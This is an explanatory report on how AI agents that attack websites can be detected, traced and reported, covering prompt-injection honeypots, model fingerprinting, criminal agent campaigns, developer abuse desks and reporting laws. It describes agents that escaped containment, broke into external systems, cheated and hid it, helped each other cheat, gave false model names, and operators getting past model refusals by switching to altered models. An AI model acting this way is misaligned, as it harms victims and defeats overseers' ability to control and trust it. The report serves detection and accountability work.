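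Some of the agents got past every defence. But Fayolle and colleagues could tell each agent from human visitors and from the other agents by combining all three kinds of data. Attempts to disguise an agent often made it easier to detect, probably because the false details didn't match the rest.

These results come from a small set of agents that the researchers chose themselves. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) points out that an agent's behaviour depends on its prompt, which makes it harder to recognise than a bot that follows a fixed routine. Most websites also don't record this much about their visitors. The supplier in the invented case had no such data, because the shop owner's agent guessed passwords over SSH and didn't use a browser.

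Response time can distinguish people from machines, but is much worse at distinguishing AI agents from simpler programs. In tests by the nonprofit Palisade Research, agents running on GPT-4o typically answered within 1.7 seconds, faster than a person can read and type. Most of the ordinary bots that attacked Palisade's decoys were just as fast.

Slow responses are ambiguous too. Symantec's *How AI Revived a Stalled Attack on a U.S. Retailer* (2026) examines a September break-in in which scripts came at least seven seconds apart, with pauses of two to eight minutes before a change of strategy. Symantec's analysts concluded, with moderate confidence, that a person was copying text back and forth between an AI tool and the hacked server. An agent that reasons at length before each step might leave similar gaps.

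The same attack shows what machine-written commands look like. On the second day, the attackers typed short commands and made three typos in 110 actions, including "pwoershell". They ran the same blocked program five times in about 20 minutes. The next day, they submitted around 50 scripts with a median length of more than 500 characters and no typos. The scripts printed a label above each result, and some had comments that stated a hypothesis, referred to earlier results and corrected a previous conclusion.

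Symantec's analysts are highly confident that an AI wrote those scripts, and they are probably right. But a person was running the attack, so AI-written code doesn't establish that an agent was acting on its own. The same doubt remained about the RubyGems packages that a detector rated as entirely AI-generated. Abuse desks also rarely see such scripts, because the scripts are on the victim's machine and the usual report form has fields for addresses and times.

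An AI agent may change its approach when an attempt fails. daily.dev summarises an experiment in which a decoy website received 58 requests in 19 minutes through one exit point of the anonymity network Tor. The visitor switched between several programs, picked out fake passwords hidden in the page's code and changed its strategy partway through. The researcher who ran the decoy thought the visitor was an AI agent. That seems likely, but a skilled person could match the average rate of one request every 20 seconds, and a conventional script can work through a list of fallbacks.

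### Decoys that ask questions

A decoy can also test whether its visitor understands language. *LLM Agent Honeypot* (Reworr and Volkov, 2024) describes one that Palisade built, a server that looks easy to break into over SSH. Its login banner, files and command results contain prompt injections, which are planted instructions meant to divert a language model from its task. One is an instruction for any language model reading it to run cat8193, a made-up command. The decoy may then prompt the visitor for the name of the first US president.

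An ordinary bot doesn't follow these injected instructions because it can't interpret them. A person could follow them but would take longer than 1.7 seconds. Palisade therefore counts a visitor as a potential AI agent if it follows the instructions, and as a confirmed one if it also answers quickly.

| Period | Interactions | Potential agents | Confirmed agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| First three months or so | 8,130,731 | 8 | Not given separately |
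| Up to December 2025 | 16,629,593 | 14 | 3 |

The later figures, from Palisade Research's public dashboard for the project, *LLM Agent Honeypot*, amount to one confirmed agent in about 5.5 million interactions. At least one of the potential agents was probably a person playing along, since its commands were often more than ten seconds apart.

AI agents were surely a tiny share of this traffic, but the count is a poor estimate of how many there are now. Palisade started with only ten addresses, and its test misses any agent that ignores the injection. The figures also end before the wave of AI hacking tools that Shadowserver began tracking in 2026.

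Newer models also recognise the trick. In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) planted an injection that asked attacking agents to reply with their model's name. In 30 runs with five models, no agent gave its model's real name. All identified the message as a prompt injection during the attack, and many then suspected a trap. They still sent 27 replies, mostly empty or with a made-up name, so the injection could reveal that a language model was present, but not which one.

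Pasquini and colleagues had more success when they made the question look like part of an ordinary service. One of their decoys offers access keys for electrical substations. To get the keys, a visitor must name the model it is using and write several short texts, such as a log entry for planned maintenance. In a comparison on the same decoy, the agent gave its true model in 14 of 15 runs.

The researchers ran attacks with 15 models and tried to identify each model from what it had submitted. They used the first plausible model name the agent gave, ignoring placeholders and a list of outdated models that agents often claim to be. If the agent gave no plausible name, they compared how often short sequences of letters appeared in its writing and in samples from known models. Using both methods, they identified the right model in 90–92% of runs on two decoys, compared with about half using writing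 style alone.

Without being told to lie, agents gave at least one false name in 32% of runs, usually that of an older, well-known model. Thirteen of the 15 models claimed at some point to be a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In one run, Grok 4.6 identified itself 123 times, using 69 different strings. Anyone who believed the first name in the log would have been wrong in about a quarter of all runs, and would often have complained to Anthropic or OpenAI about another company's model.

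Deliberate concealment is a bigger problem. When the researchers told six models to give a particular false name, the share of runs in which the declared name was right fell from 95% to 8%. The accuracy of identifying models by their writing style fell only from 81% to 77%. (These rates are higher than in the main test, which had more models and more varied tasks.) But the style method can only choose among models it has samples of, so it would misidentify an unfamiliar model as the known one with the most similar style.

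Another decoy identifies the harness, the software that connects a model to its tools. It leaves a request unanswered for 150 seconds and records how long the visitor waits before giving up, because each harness has its own time limit. It also leaks fake passwords, which some harnesses partly blank out before the model reads them. With these and similar checks, Pasquini and colleagues correctly identified which of four harnesses was in use in 92% of runs. An agent can't easily disguise its harness, since the harness controls these details.

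In a small trial on the public internet, these decoys recorded real attacks, including one by DeepSeek-V4.1 in a harness that the researchers hadn't tested, so they could help identify the software behind an attack. But an ordinary victim has no such decoy, and an abuse desk opens the report after the visitor has left, so neither can ask the visitor to write a maintenance log.

### How misused agents came to light

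Investigators learned far more about several criminal uses of agents in 2026, mostly by getting hold of the attackers' own files or instructions.

Symantec's discovery began with a decoy that posed as an unprotected AI service. Some criminals look for such services so they can run a language model at the owner's expense, a practice known as LLMjacking. *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the decoy logged more than 127,000 requests from tens of thousands of addresses. In the summer of 2026, one group of operators sent it their agent's complete instructions, expecting a model to carry them out.

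The instructions told the agent to work for up to 100,000 steps without human approval, finding new targets, stealing passwords and installing software that mines cryptocurrency. *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (Markovic, 2026) adds that a second request came from a different address a day later and contained a hidden script to install mining software. A victim who reported the first address would have had no obvious reason to connect it with the second.

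The hacking tool that Sysdig watched in June was discovered in much the same way. Its developer ran it on somebody else's open model server, which Sysdig could observe, and the tool sent its instructions with every request. The developer was still testing it on private practice targets, so Clark doesn't rule out a legitimate purpose for the tool itself.

CARBONATO is a botnet built around an AI agent. It breaks into servers whose owners have left Docker, a program for running packaged software, open to the internet. It then installs a free agent framework and gives the agent 39 lines of instructions to follow orders sent over the messaging app Telegram, keep its access and collect passwords. ThreatDown's researchers found the operators' software in August, in an online registry with no password (*CARBONATO*, 2026). Internet scanning services had listed the registry since May, so the evidence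 was public for about three months before anyone recognised it.

Acronis' *BOSSAI* (2026) describes a lone operator in Taiwan who used 12 agents against hundreds of organisations in 11 countries. The agents broke into universities and emergency services and stole medical data. Commercial models repeatedly refused to do the hacking, so the operator switched to models altered not to refuse. Acronis knows about the refusals because it could examine the operator's infrastructure.

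BOSSAI's operator had told the agents not to bother them, so the agents made some choices the operator might not have wanted, such as passing over a Honduran military base because they considered it out of scope. This was still misuse, since the operator had told the agents to break into organisations. But a victim's log would look the same if an agent had picked that victim against its operator's wishes.

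*Keep going, bro. You've got this!* (Biasini, 2026) analyses prompt logs that Talos, Cisco's security research group, collected from attackers' machines. Programs such as Claude Code and Cursor leave these logs on the computers that run them. The logs show people asking for malicious software and often getting it after simply saying they had permission. A prompt log is the best evidence for telling rogue agents from misused ones because it records what the person asked for, but an abuse desk won't see it unless the customer hands it over.

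| Case | What investigators obtained | Where they got it |
|---|---|---|
| Cryptomining agent | The agent's full instructions | A decoy AI service |
| Hacking tool seen in June | Instructions for each stage of an attack | An open model server |
| CARBONATO | 4.3 GB of the operators' software | A registry the operators had left open |
| BOSSAI | Details of 12 agents and their tools | The operator's infrastructure |
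| Talos's study | Prompts from many attackers | The attackers' own machines |

None of these discoveries appears to have begun with an abuse report. The top three clearly began with a decoy or an open server. Some victims may well have complained about the same attacks, but a complaint about password theft or scanning wouldn't have revealed that an AI agent was responsible.

Most of these attackers were careless. Investigators see much less when an operator pays for a model and secures their own servers. In May, Sysdig studied an attack in which an agent reached a company's internal database in four moves. The model ran somewhere Sysdig couldn't observe, so its researchers saw only what the agent did.

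Rogue agents would be especially hard to find by these methods. The shop owner pays for a model, so the agent does not need to steal computing power from a decoy. If investigators found the agent's instructions, they would see only a task to collect prices from a supplier.

### What a good filter would do with a million reports

Suppose a large cloud company receives a million abuse reports, 100 of which are about rogue agents, and its filter flags 99% of those 100 and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. These numbers are invented, and a real filter would probably be less accurate because an ordinary log contains so little information.

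| Reports | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| About rogue agents | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| About anything else | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| All | 10,098 | 989,902 | 1,000,000 |

The chance that a flagged report is really about a rogue agent is

99 / (99 + 9,999) ≈ 0.0098

or slightly less than 1%. The filter is right about 99% of individual reports, but other reports outnumber those about rogue agents by 9,999 to one, so even a small error rate produces far more false alarms than correct ones.

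Such a filter could still save a lot of work. At five minutes a report, the company's staff could check every report the filter flagged in about 840 hours, or roughly five months for one person, while reading all million reports would take more than 80,000 hours. But the company couldn't sensibly let the filter act by itself. If it automatically told customers that their AI agents had gone rogue, 9,999 of its 10,098 notices would be wrong, and customers would soon ignore them.

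For half the flags to be correct, the company would have to cut false alarms to about one in 10,000 other reports. A second check as accurate as the filter would achieve this if the two made unrelated mistakes. But in practice the clues overlap. An ordinary attack script responds quickly and makes no typing errors, so a check on timing and a check on typing could both mistake it for an AI agent.

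Palisade's decoy produces far fewer false alarms. It flagged 14 of 16.6 million interactions, so even if all 14 flags were wrong, its false alarm rate was below one in a million. The decoy asks a question, and a program that can't understand it is very unlikely to answer it by accident. The drawback is that nobody knows how many agents read the question and ignored it.

The example also assumes that a filter could recognise rogue agents. A real filter could at best look for AI agents of any kind, so its correct flags would include agents that people were misusing. Staff would then have to ask each customer what they had told their agent to do, and a criminal could claim that the agent had gone rogue.

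### Agents that carry identification

If agents identified themselves reliably, recipients wouldn't have to guess whether one was responsible. Some AI companies publish the IP address ranges their crawlers and agents use, so a website's owner can check whether a visitor claiming to come from OpenAI really does. Cloudflare, which served 22.7% of websites in May 2026 by the count Fayolle and colleagues cite, keeps its own lists of AI crawlers' names and addresses and lets customers block those crawlers.

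Published ranges work only when the agent connects directly. They wouldn't have helped the London councils identify the requests that came through RubyDoc.info. A range also identifies only the company, which may be running thousands of agents.

Web Bot Auth, which Cloudflare has promoted since 2025, replaces the address check with a digital signature. The company behind an agent creates a pair of keys, publishes one on its website and keeps the other secret. The agent's software signs each web request with the secret key, and the site checks the signature with the published one. An impostor can't produce a valid signature without the secret key. Each signature also covers its expiry time and the name of the site the agent is visiting, so a signature copied from another site's log won't work.

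OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signed its requests in 2025, and Amazon began offering signatures to customers who run agents in its cloud browser. Going into 2026, the main adopters were large companies with a commercial reason to sign, since a website that blocks unknown bots may admit one it can verify. Signing is voluntary and most traffic is unsigned, so a missing signature is not evidence that the sender is an AI agent or has bad intentions.

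In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Chan, Kolt and colleagues proposed more detailed identification, in which each running copy of an AI system, such as one conversation or one agent at work, would have its own identifier. People dealing with the system could use the identifier to look up information about it. The proposal also addresses cases where somebody encounters a malfunctioning system and doesn't know whom to contact to shut it down, as happened to the supplier's administrator.

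These schemes suit rogue agents better than misused ones in one respect, because a rogue agent's operator meant no harm and may have been happy to include the identifier, while a criminal has good reason to leave it out. If OpenAI's agents had signed their edits on the German wiki, the moderator could have known whom to write to on the day the posts began, without relying on names that anyone could type.

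Even if the operator cooperates, the agent may send requests without its identifier. If the agent's browser adds the signatures, the agent can avoid them by sending a request from the command line or through someone else's service. It might do this without intending to conceal anything, for example by trying another tool after the browser failed. The agent in AISI's test used Tor, which would also have defeated a check of its address.

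Web Bot Auth also covers only web requests. If the shop owner's agent had used a browser that signs its requests to look for prices, the supplier's web log would identify the company behind the agent. The password guesses over SSH would still carry no signature. The administrator could link the two by noticing 203.0.113.40 in both logs, but would have to think to check the web log after an attack on SSH.

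## How could reporting channels be adapted for AI agents?

A developer may be able to recognise its own agent from its records even when the agent carried no identification. In May and July 2026, RubyGems and Hugging Face each held evidence that OpenAI could have checked against its records. The easiest improvement would probably be to give victims somewhere to send such evidence and to require someone to respond. Reporting laws would have helped less with identifying the agents, because a developer's deadline for reporting an incident generally starts when it learns of the incident.

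Four of the ideas here are inferences from the 2026 incidents: abuse desks at AI developers, faster routing by cloud companies, new report fields and a clearing house. The hotlines, the laws and the calls for outside investigators come from published sources.

### An abuse desk at the developer

A developer's abuse desk would accept reports from anyone and compare them with the developer's records. It would confirm receipt within a day and give a first answer within three days. It could answer that the agent belonged to the developer, that the agent belonged to a customer, or that the desk had found no match. This would fix the third of the five steps to a warning, which is getting the report to the right party. It would also help with the fourth, because the developer can stop an agent that runs on its servers.

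RubyGems could have asked OpenAI about particular packages and upload times. That is much easier to answer than whether OpenAI's agents had misbehaved anywhere, the question behind its later review. Given a time, a target and an odd package name, a company might need to search only a few minutes of records.

If the agent belonged to a customer, the desk could warn the customer or pause the agent without telling the victim who the customer was. AWS already protects its customers' identities this way. The desk could also count these cases by model, which no cloud company can do from traffic alone.

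A reply of "no match" would be weak evidence that no agent was involved, because the agent might run on downloaded weights or a contractor might hold the records. A desk should therefore say which records it searched, so that the victim doesn't mistake an incomplete search for an all-clear.

A developer has a better reason to read these reports than a host does, because a fault in its model could affect every customer. But it may also want to avoid embarrassment, and a desk that answers only to the team running the agents could suppress a true report. OpenAI apparently knew about the German wiki in June but did not tell the public until September. Publishing the number of reports, the number of matches and the median response time would make suppression harder.

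OpenAI has improved the flow of information in the other direction. *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published on 16 September 2026, sets out a voluntary process for tracking, investigating and disclosing misalignment. OpenAI released it with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months. According to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026), the company was also introducing a new internal process for reporting safety issues. That could help in cases like the alert of 27 June, when the staff on call saw the evidence but OpenAI's leaders didn't grasp its importance, though a victim who doesn't know whose agent attacked them still needs a way to ask.

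The victim also has to guess which developer to ask. A shared form that sends one question to several developers would avoid this and would be especially useful when an agent has given a false name.

### When the traffic comes from a developer's own account

Cloud companies know who pays for each account, so they could mark the accounts that belong to AI developers and send any complaint about them straight to a team at the developer that can stop the agents. AWS customers can already name a security contact. Cloud companies and developers would still have to agree on who that contact is and require a person to look at each complaint within hours.

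If the Azure account behind most of the German wiki's edits was OpenAI's, marking it could have turned a routine spam complaint into a question for OpenAI's safety staff about why the company's research system was posting on a hobbyist's website.

The mark would have to cover contractors too. An outside company built the practice environments in which Claude models attacked real organisations. A complaint about such a test could easily reach a contractor who assumes the traffic is part of the exercise. Agents can also send traffic from outside the marked account, as they did when they sent requests through RubyDoc.info.

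### Evidence worth asking for

Addresses and times are enough to find a rented server. The investigators who identified OpenAI's agents relied much more on what the agents had written and what they were looking for. A report form could ask for these details without requiring the victim to decide whether an AI was responsible:

| Field | Example | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Exact times in UTC and the target's address | Failed logins from 02:14 on Tuesday | Finding the run in the operator's or developer's records |
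| Text the visitor left | Usernames, messages, package names, code comments | Matching incidents at different victims |
| Information it seemed to want | A supplier's prices | Spotting a harmless task behind an attack |
| Changes of method | Web requests blocked, then password guesses | Separating an agent from a simple script |
| Any identification | A signed request or a model's name | Choosing whom to ask first |
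| Evidence kept | Original logs and copies of deleted files | Later investigation |
| Permission to share | AI developers and CERTs, but not the public | Forwarding without another round of emails |

These fields could go into an optional extension of X-ARF, a format for machine-readable abuse reports. Most victims would leave several of them blank, but one copied message or odd username could be more useful than another thousand lines of failed logins.

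Whoever runs an AI agent usually has better evidence about an incident than the victim who reports it. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) takes accident reporting in aviation, healthcare and industry as a model, because those systems collect near-misses as well as accidents and let investigators look for root causes across many cases. Finding root causes for an agent requires records such as its instructions and the actions it took, which a victim doesn't have.

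Cloud companies could collect a little of this information by asking customers, when closing a case, "Did an AI agent do this without your instruction, and if so, which model was it using?" In the invented case, AWS would then learn what the shop owner had found in the agent's history. Some customers would guess and some criminals would lie, but the question would take very little effort to add, and honest customers are the people most likely to know that their agent went rogue.

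### Comparing reports from different victims

A clearing house would collect reports from package registries, website owners, cloud companies and CERTs, and look for details that recur. Joining separate reports into a pattern is the fifth step to a warning, and none of the measures above would do this across companies.

Consider the forty shop owners again. Suppose that each of their forty suppliers has an independent chance *r* of reporting the attack, and that an analyst needs at least two reports to notice a pattern. With *n* victims in view, the chance of getting two or more reports is

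*P* = 1 − (1 − *r*)^*n* − *nr*(1 − *r*)^(*n* − 1)

If only one supplier in twenty reports, a cloud company that hosts seven of the agents has about a 4% chance of receiving two reports. A clearing house that covers all forty has a 60% chance. If one in ten reports, those chances rise to 15% and 92%.

These figures assume that the analyst can tell which reports belong together, which is often the harder part. Forty complaints about failed SSH logins would go unnoticed among millions of others, but an analyst might spot them if they all mentioned a search for wholesale prices just before the password guessing. So a clearing house depends on the extra fields, or on cloud companies asking their customers about agents.

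Some organisations already do parts of the job. Shadowserver sends reports to thousands of networks, and the OpenSSF database combines information about malicious packages. The OECD runs a public monitor of AI incidents, but it works from news coverage. OECD's *AI Agents Escape Containment and Hack External Systems, Prompting Congressional Scrutiny* (2026), an entry dated 10 August, covers the attacks by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents, which the companies had already disclosed. The monitor is useful for studying known incidents, but it can't warn about odd posts that no journalist has reported.

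Shadowserver would be a sensible host for a clearing house because it already has the contacts and shares data for free. It would need money for analysts, and it would also need reports from small websites, which its scans and decoys don't supply.

### Hotlines for AI agents

Other agents may notice a rogue agent before any person does. Euronews' *Got a rogue AI?* (2026) reported on 16 September that two new hotlines let AI agents report suspected misbehaviour by other agents. A hotline could fix the first two steps, noticing the harm and reporting it, in places outsiders can't see, such as the message board inside OpenAI's package store.

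Greenblatt, the chief scientist at Redwood Research, lists a hotline for AIs in a public profile and asks humans not to use it. The profile also gives public keys that an agent can use to encrypt a message so that only Greenblatt can read it. Copies of the keys are available in several places, with advice not to trust them if they differ. This protects against a fake hotline that collects agents' reports for someone else.

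Reporting channels for AI agents are attractive because one honest agent might be enough to expose misbehaviour. If *n* agents see the same misbehaviour and each independently reports it with probability *p*, the probability of at least one report is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. If each of the 1,200 or so agents in OpenAI's unsanctioned exchanges had a one-in-a-thousand chance of reporting, the probability of at least one report would be about 70%.

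But copies of one model wouldn't decide independently whether to report. They have the same training and often the same task, so perhaps all of them would report or none would. The agents on the German wiki were helping each other cheat, which is some reason to expect that none would.

An agent may also lack permission to write to outsiders. If it breaks out of a sandbox to report another agent, or sends a stranger its employer's confidential files, it has taken an unauthorised action. Developers could avoid this problem by providing an approved internal hotline that agents can reach from inside a sandbox. An outside recipient would still be useful if the developer ignored internal reports, but the developer would have to specify in advance what an agent may send.

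Even without a hotline, agents have already started writing to people. In *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns*, Schneier (2026) published two such emails and called them "vaguely coherent". The sender of one described itself as a Claude agent with a rented server, $4.75 in cryptocurrency and 24 hours to turn that money into $10. It had set up its own mail server to send the message. Nothing in an email like this proves that an agent wrote it, and the same would be true of messages sent to a hotline.

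### What the law requires now

The main reporting laws differ in who must report. The EU's AI Act and the laws of California and New York require AI developers to report, while the EU's NIS2 directive requires important organisations to report cyber incidents they suffer, whoever caused them.

| Law | Status in December 2026 | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with its code of practice | In force | 2 to 15 days after the developer becomes aware, depending on the harm | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
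| California's SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable public authority in the 24-hour cases |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident occurred | A new office in the state's financial regulator |
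| EU's NIS2 directive | In force through national laws | Early warning in 24 hours, fuller notice in 72 hours, final report a month later | A CERT or national authority |

Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", in practice the most capable ones, to report serious incidents without undue delay. The code of practice, which OpenAI has signed in full, sets specific deadlines. Developers have two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* reports limits of five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and fifteen for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

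The attack on Hugging Face plausibly counts as a serious breach. The agents' use of the German wiki is harder to classify because it did little measurable damage, and The Next Web concludes that it fits none of the code's categories cleanly. According to Nolan (2026), *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, OpenAI sent the EU a report about the wiki, but the European Commission wouldn't say when it arrived.

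California's triggers are much narrower. SB 53 defines a "critical safety incident" as death or injury after someone steals or tampers with a model's weights, death or injury from loss of control of a model, harm from a catastrophic risk, or a model deceiving its developer to escape controls. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Deception counts only if it occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

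OpenAI's agents took steps to hide their cheating, so a lawyer could argue that the deception clause applies. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, an AI watchdog, told Nolan that the US transparency laws passed so far wouldn't cover these events. That seems right for the wiki incident and at least arguable for the Hugging Face one. New York's amended law has a shorter deadline than California's but uses much the same definitions, so it won't cover many more cases.

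NIS2 requires medium-sized and large organisations in sectors such as energy, health and digital infrastructure, along with some smaller ones, to report significant incidents that affect them. An incident is significant if it could severely disrupt the organisation's services, cause it serious financial loss or do considerable damage to others. In its early warning, the organisation must state whether it suspects an unlawful or malicious act. This is hard to judge when a rogue agent is involved, because the agent can break into a system without any person intending harm.

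Outside victims have different options under each law. Under SB 53, a victim can report directly to California's emergency office, which must accept reports from the public as well as developers, but only for the narrow set of critical safety incidents. Under NIS2, a covered victim must report, and others may do so voluntarily. Under the AI Act, the developer files the incident report, but a victim's email could start the developer's reporting period by alerting it to the incident. The code encourages companies to help outsiders send them information about serious incidents, and an abuse desk would be an obvious way to do that.

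Developers' reports don't automatically become public warnings. European reports go to officials, and SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law. Officials could spot a pattern and alert other websites, but only if they have enough staff and compare the reports.

### Calls for disclosure and outside investigation

The German wiki made disclosure a political issue. Two Democratic members of Congress, Pat Ryan and Greg Casar, had written to OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack to ask whether it knew of similar cases. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident*, says that OpenAI's reply of 31 August left out the wiki, although one of their questions fairly clearly covered it. Mowshowitz concludes that disclosure of rogue AI activity must be mandatory. The omission strongly supports that view, because a company that withholds a known case from members of Congress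 is unlikely to volunteer every case to the public.

OpenAI said in its defence that the industry had no clear standard for reporting misalignment. This is partly fair, because the wiki case fits the European categories badly. A better rule would apply whether or not there was damage, for example whenever an agent gets round its restrictions and acts on someone else's system. This wording is an inference from the 2026 cases. It would cover the wiki, RubyGems and the failed attempts on data providers, but not the far more common case of an agent cheating inside its own test environment.

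Even with disclosure, the company describes its own failure. METR, the research nonprofit that helped examine the Hugging Face attack, published a proposal on 28 July for deeper investigations. As The Decoder summarises it, companies would log misalignment incidents systematically, and independent researchers would lead or review investigations of the worst ones. Investigators would ask which models and safeguards were involved, whether copies of a model colluded, whether the agents would have behaved worse in other circumstances, and whether particular training runs had rewarded the behaviour.

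To answer these questions, the researchers would need to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. They might also retrain a model without part of its data to see whether the behaviour disappears. METR acknowledges that all this could take weeks or months, so it suggests a narrower investigation to release basic facts sooner.

The actual review fell well short of this. Nolan reports that the investigators had only a few days at OpenAI's offices and that OpenAI set the terms. David Krueger, a machine learning professor at the University of Montreal, said groups like METR have to consider the risk of losing access when deciding how hard to push. Money is probably a smaller obstacle, since METR raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, partly to investigate incidents.

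A government investigator wouldn't need the company's permission. Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI proposed a federal body modelled on the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes in the United States. The new body could compel documents and testimony and bring in outside experts, according to Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'*. It would open an investigation only when clear triggers were met and would limit it to the incident. The law would protect certain confidential information.

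Such a body would mostly help after someone had recognised a serious incident. But it could order a company to preserve its records before logs are lost, and its findings would give other victims names and phrases to search for.

In September, the Republican senator Josh Hawley opened a subcommittee investigation with 16 questions for OpenAI to answer by 1 October, and the Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal sent a separate letter with a deadline a week earlier, as midian182 reports in *OpenAI faces Senate probe over Hugging Face breach*. METR's president, Chris Painter, gave the Senate written testimony on 30 September. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, thought Congress was unlikely to pass a safety law before the November election.

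Fifteen states demanded that evidence about the Hugging Face attack be preserved, according to The Next Web. Legislators from California, New York and Illinois called for an industry-wide safety agreement, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). California's legislature advanced SB 813, a bill on independent organisations that would verify AI companies' safety, according to CSIS's *METR Investigates OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident and California Legislature Advances IVO Framework*. These organisations could check whether a developer answers the abuse reports it receives, though the bill's purpose is much broader.

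### Which delays would have been shorter?

The incidents of May to July 2026 give a rough test of these measures. The table's estimates assume that a developer or cloud company takes three days to answer, except in the Hugging Face case, where a server's name would have allowed a quick check.

| Delay | Measure | Possible saving | What else had to happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| RubyGems stops the flood on 13 May; researchers name OpenAI on 11 September | Developer's abuse desk | About 118 days | Someone asks OpenAI about the packages |
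| The wiki's moderator sees spam on 2 June; OpenAI apparently finds it on 21 June | Faster cloud routing | About 16 days | The moderator complains to Microsoft, and the account is OpenAI's |
| Hugging Face ends the attack on 13 July; OpenAI makes the connection on 20 July | Developer's abuse desk | About 5 days | Hugging Face has found the server's name and sends it |
| OpenAI apparently finds the wiki on 21 June; the public learns of it on 4 September | Compulsory public disclosure within 15 days | About 60 days | The law covers incidents without serious damage |

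The RubyGems estimate is the largest, and it is also one of the more believable because the registry already had the evidence. The wiki estimate assumes that a volunteer would have filed a spam complaint, which people who run old websites seldom do. If such a complaint had reached OpenAI, it would have arrived on about 5 June, eleven days before the surge.

It is harder to judge whether a clearing house would have helped. By late May it could have received reports of the RubyGems packages, the first link lists on the wiki and thousands of strange requests at urlquery.net. An analyst with all three might have noticed the overlap in methods and targets. The overlap was easy to see in September, when investigators knew what they were looking for, but it would have been much less obvious in May among an ordinary month's other junk.

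Existing laws would have changed little. OpenAI announced its role in the Hugging Face attack a day after making the connection, well within every deadline in force. NIS2 might have helped if it applied to Hugging Face, because a CERT would have received an early warning by about 14 July, two days before Hugging Face told the public. But the CERT would still have had to think of asking AI developers.

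A broader disclosure law could have mattered more. Fifteen days from 21 June is 6 July, the day before OpenAI resumed its hacking tests and five days before the agents got into Hugging Face. Sydney Von Arx, who helped discover the wiki posts, doubts that the attack would have happened if OpenAI had disclosed them. That is possible, because public attention might have delayed the tests, but it is far from certain, since different agents probably attacked Hugging Face.

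A hotline might have worked from inside OpenAI in May or June, but nobody knows whether any of those agents would have used it. Measures that depend on victims would not have revealed the Claude intrusions that the victims didn't notice.

### Bad reports, false names and lawsuits

A new abuse desk would receive the same kinds of junk reports as existing ones, and agents could add far more. If agents complete a million tasks a day and wrongly report another agent in one task out of a thousand, a hotline gets 1,000 false reports daily. A developer's desk can cope better than most because software can check each report against the developer's records before anyone reads it. Reports whose time and target match nothing in those records can be read later. A hotline can do this only if the developer runs it or agrees to check its reports.

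False accusations are a more serious worry. Agents often misidentify their own model, and anyone can call an account "OpenAIResearcher" to embarrass the company. The desk should therefore treat a report as a private question, and a clearing house shouldn't name a developer until records or several independent kinds of evidence point to it. In the RubyGems case, this would have protected an innocent company without delaying the first message. But it gives a guilty company some control over the timing, which is one reason for a legal deadline.

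Victims may not want to share logs that contain customers' details or reveal a weakness. They could instead send a clearing house fingerprints, made by a calculation that turns each piece of text into a fixed string that is impractical to reverse. If two victims received the same odd message, their fingerprints would match, and neither would have to show anyone the message. This works well for long, unusual text but badly for IP addresses. IPv4, the older and still very common format, has only about 4.3 billion addresses, so a computer can fingerprint them all and find the one that matches. Small changes in wording also prevent a match.

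Whoever collects the data also becomes a target. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys and later probed its public systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. A clearing house should keep as little data as it can, even if that means missing some patterns.

Developers have reason to fear that a candid report will become evidence in a lawsuit. Aviation offers a partial solution. NASA runs a confidential reporting system for American pilots and others in aviation, and the regulator generally waives its penalty for someone who accidentally broke a rule and reported it within ten days. A similar rule for AI could protect prompt reports of near-misses while still letting victims sue over actual damage. It shouldn't protect a company that reports only after outsiders have found the incident, since that would remove the incentive to report early.

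Even a good form may be too much work for people who run small websites. The wiki's moderator, for example, had already spent tens of hours deleting pages. Wiki and forum software could add a "report as possible AI agent" button beside the delete button. It would send the text, time and address to the clearing house and keep a copy. Developers would only have to build the button once, but many of the affected sites were so old that nobody may install the update.

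Some rogue agents run on downloaded weights, so the model's developer can't stop them. Their hosts have to do it or, failing that, the same upstream providers, CERTs and police who deal with botnets. A report to the developer can still be worth sending, since the developer may be able to reproduce the fault and fix it in the next version.
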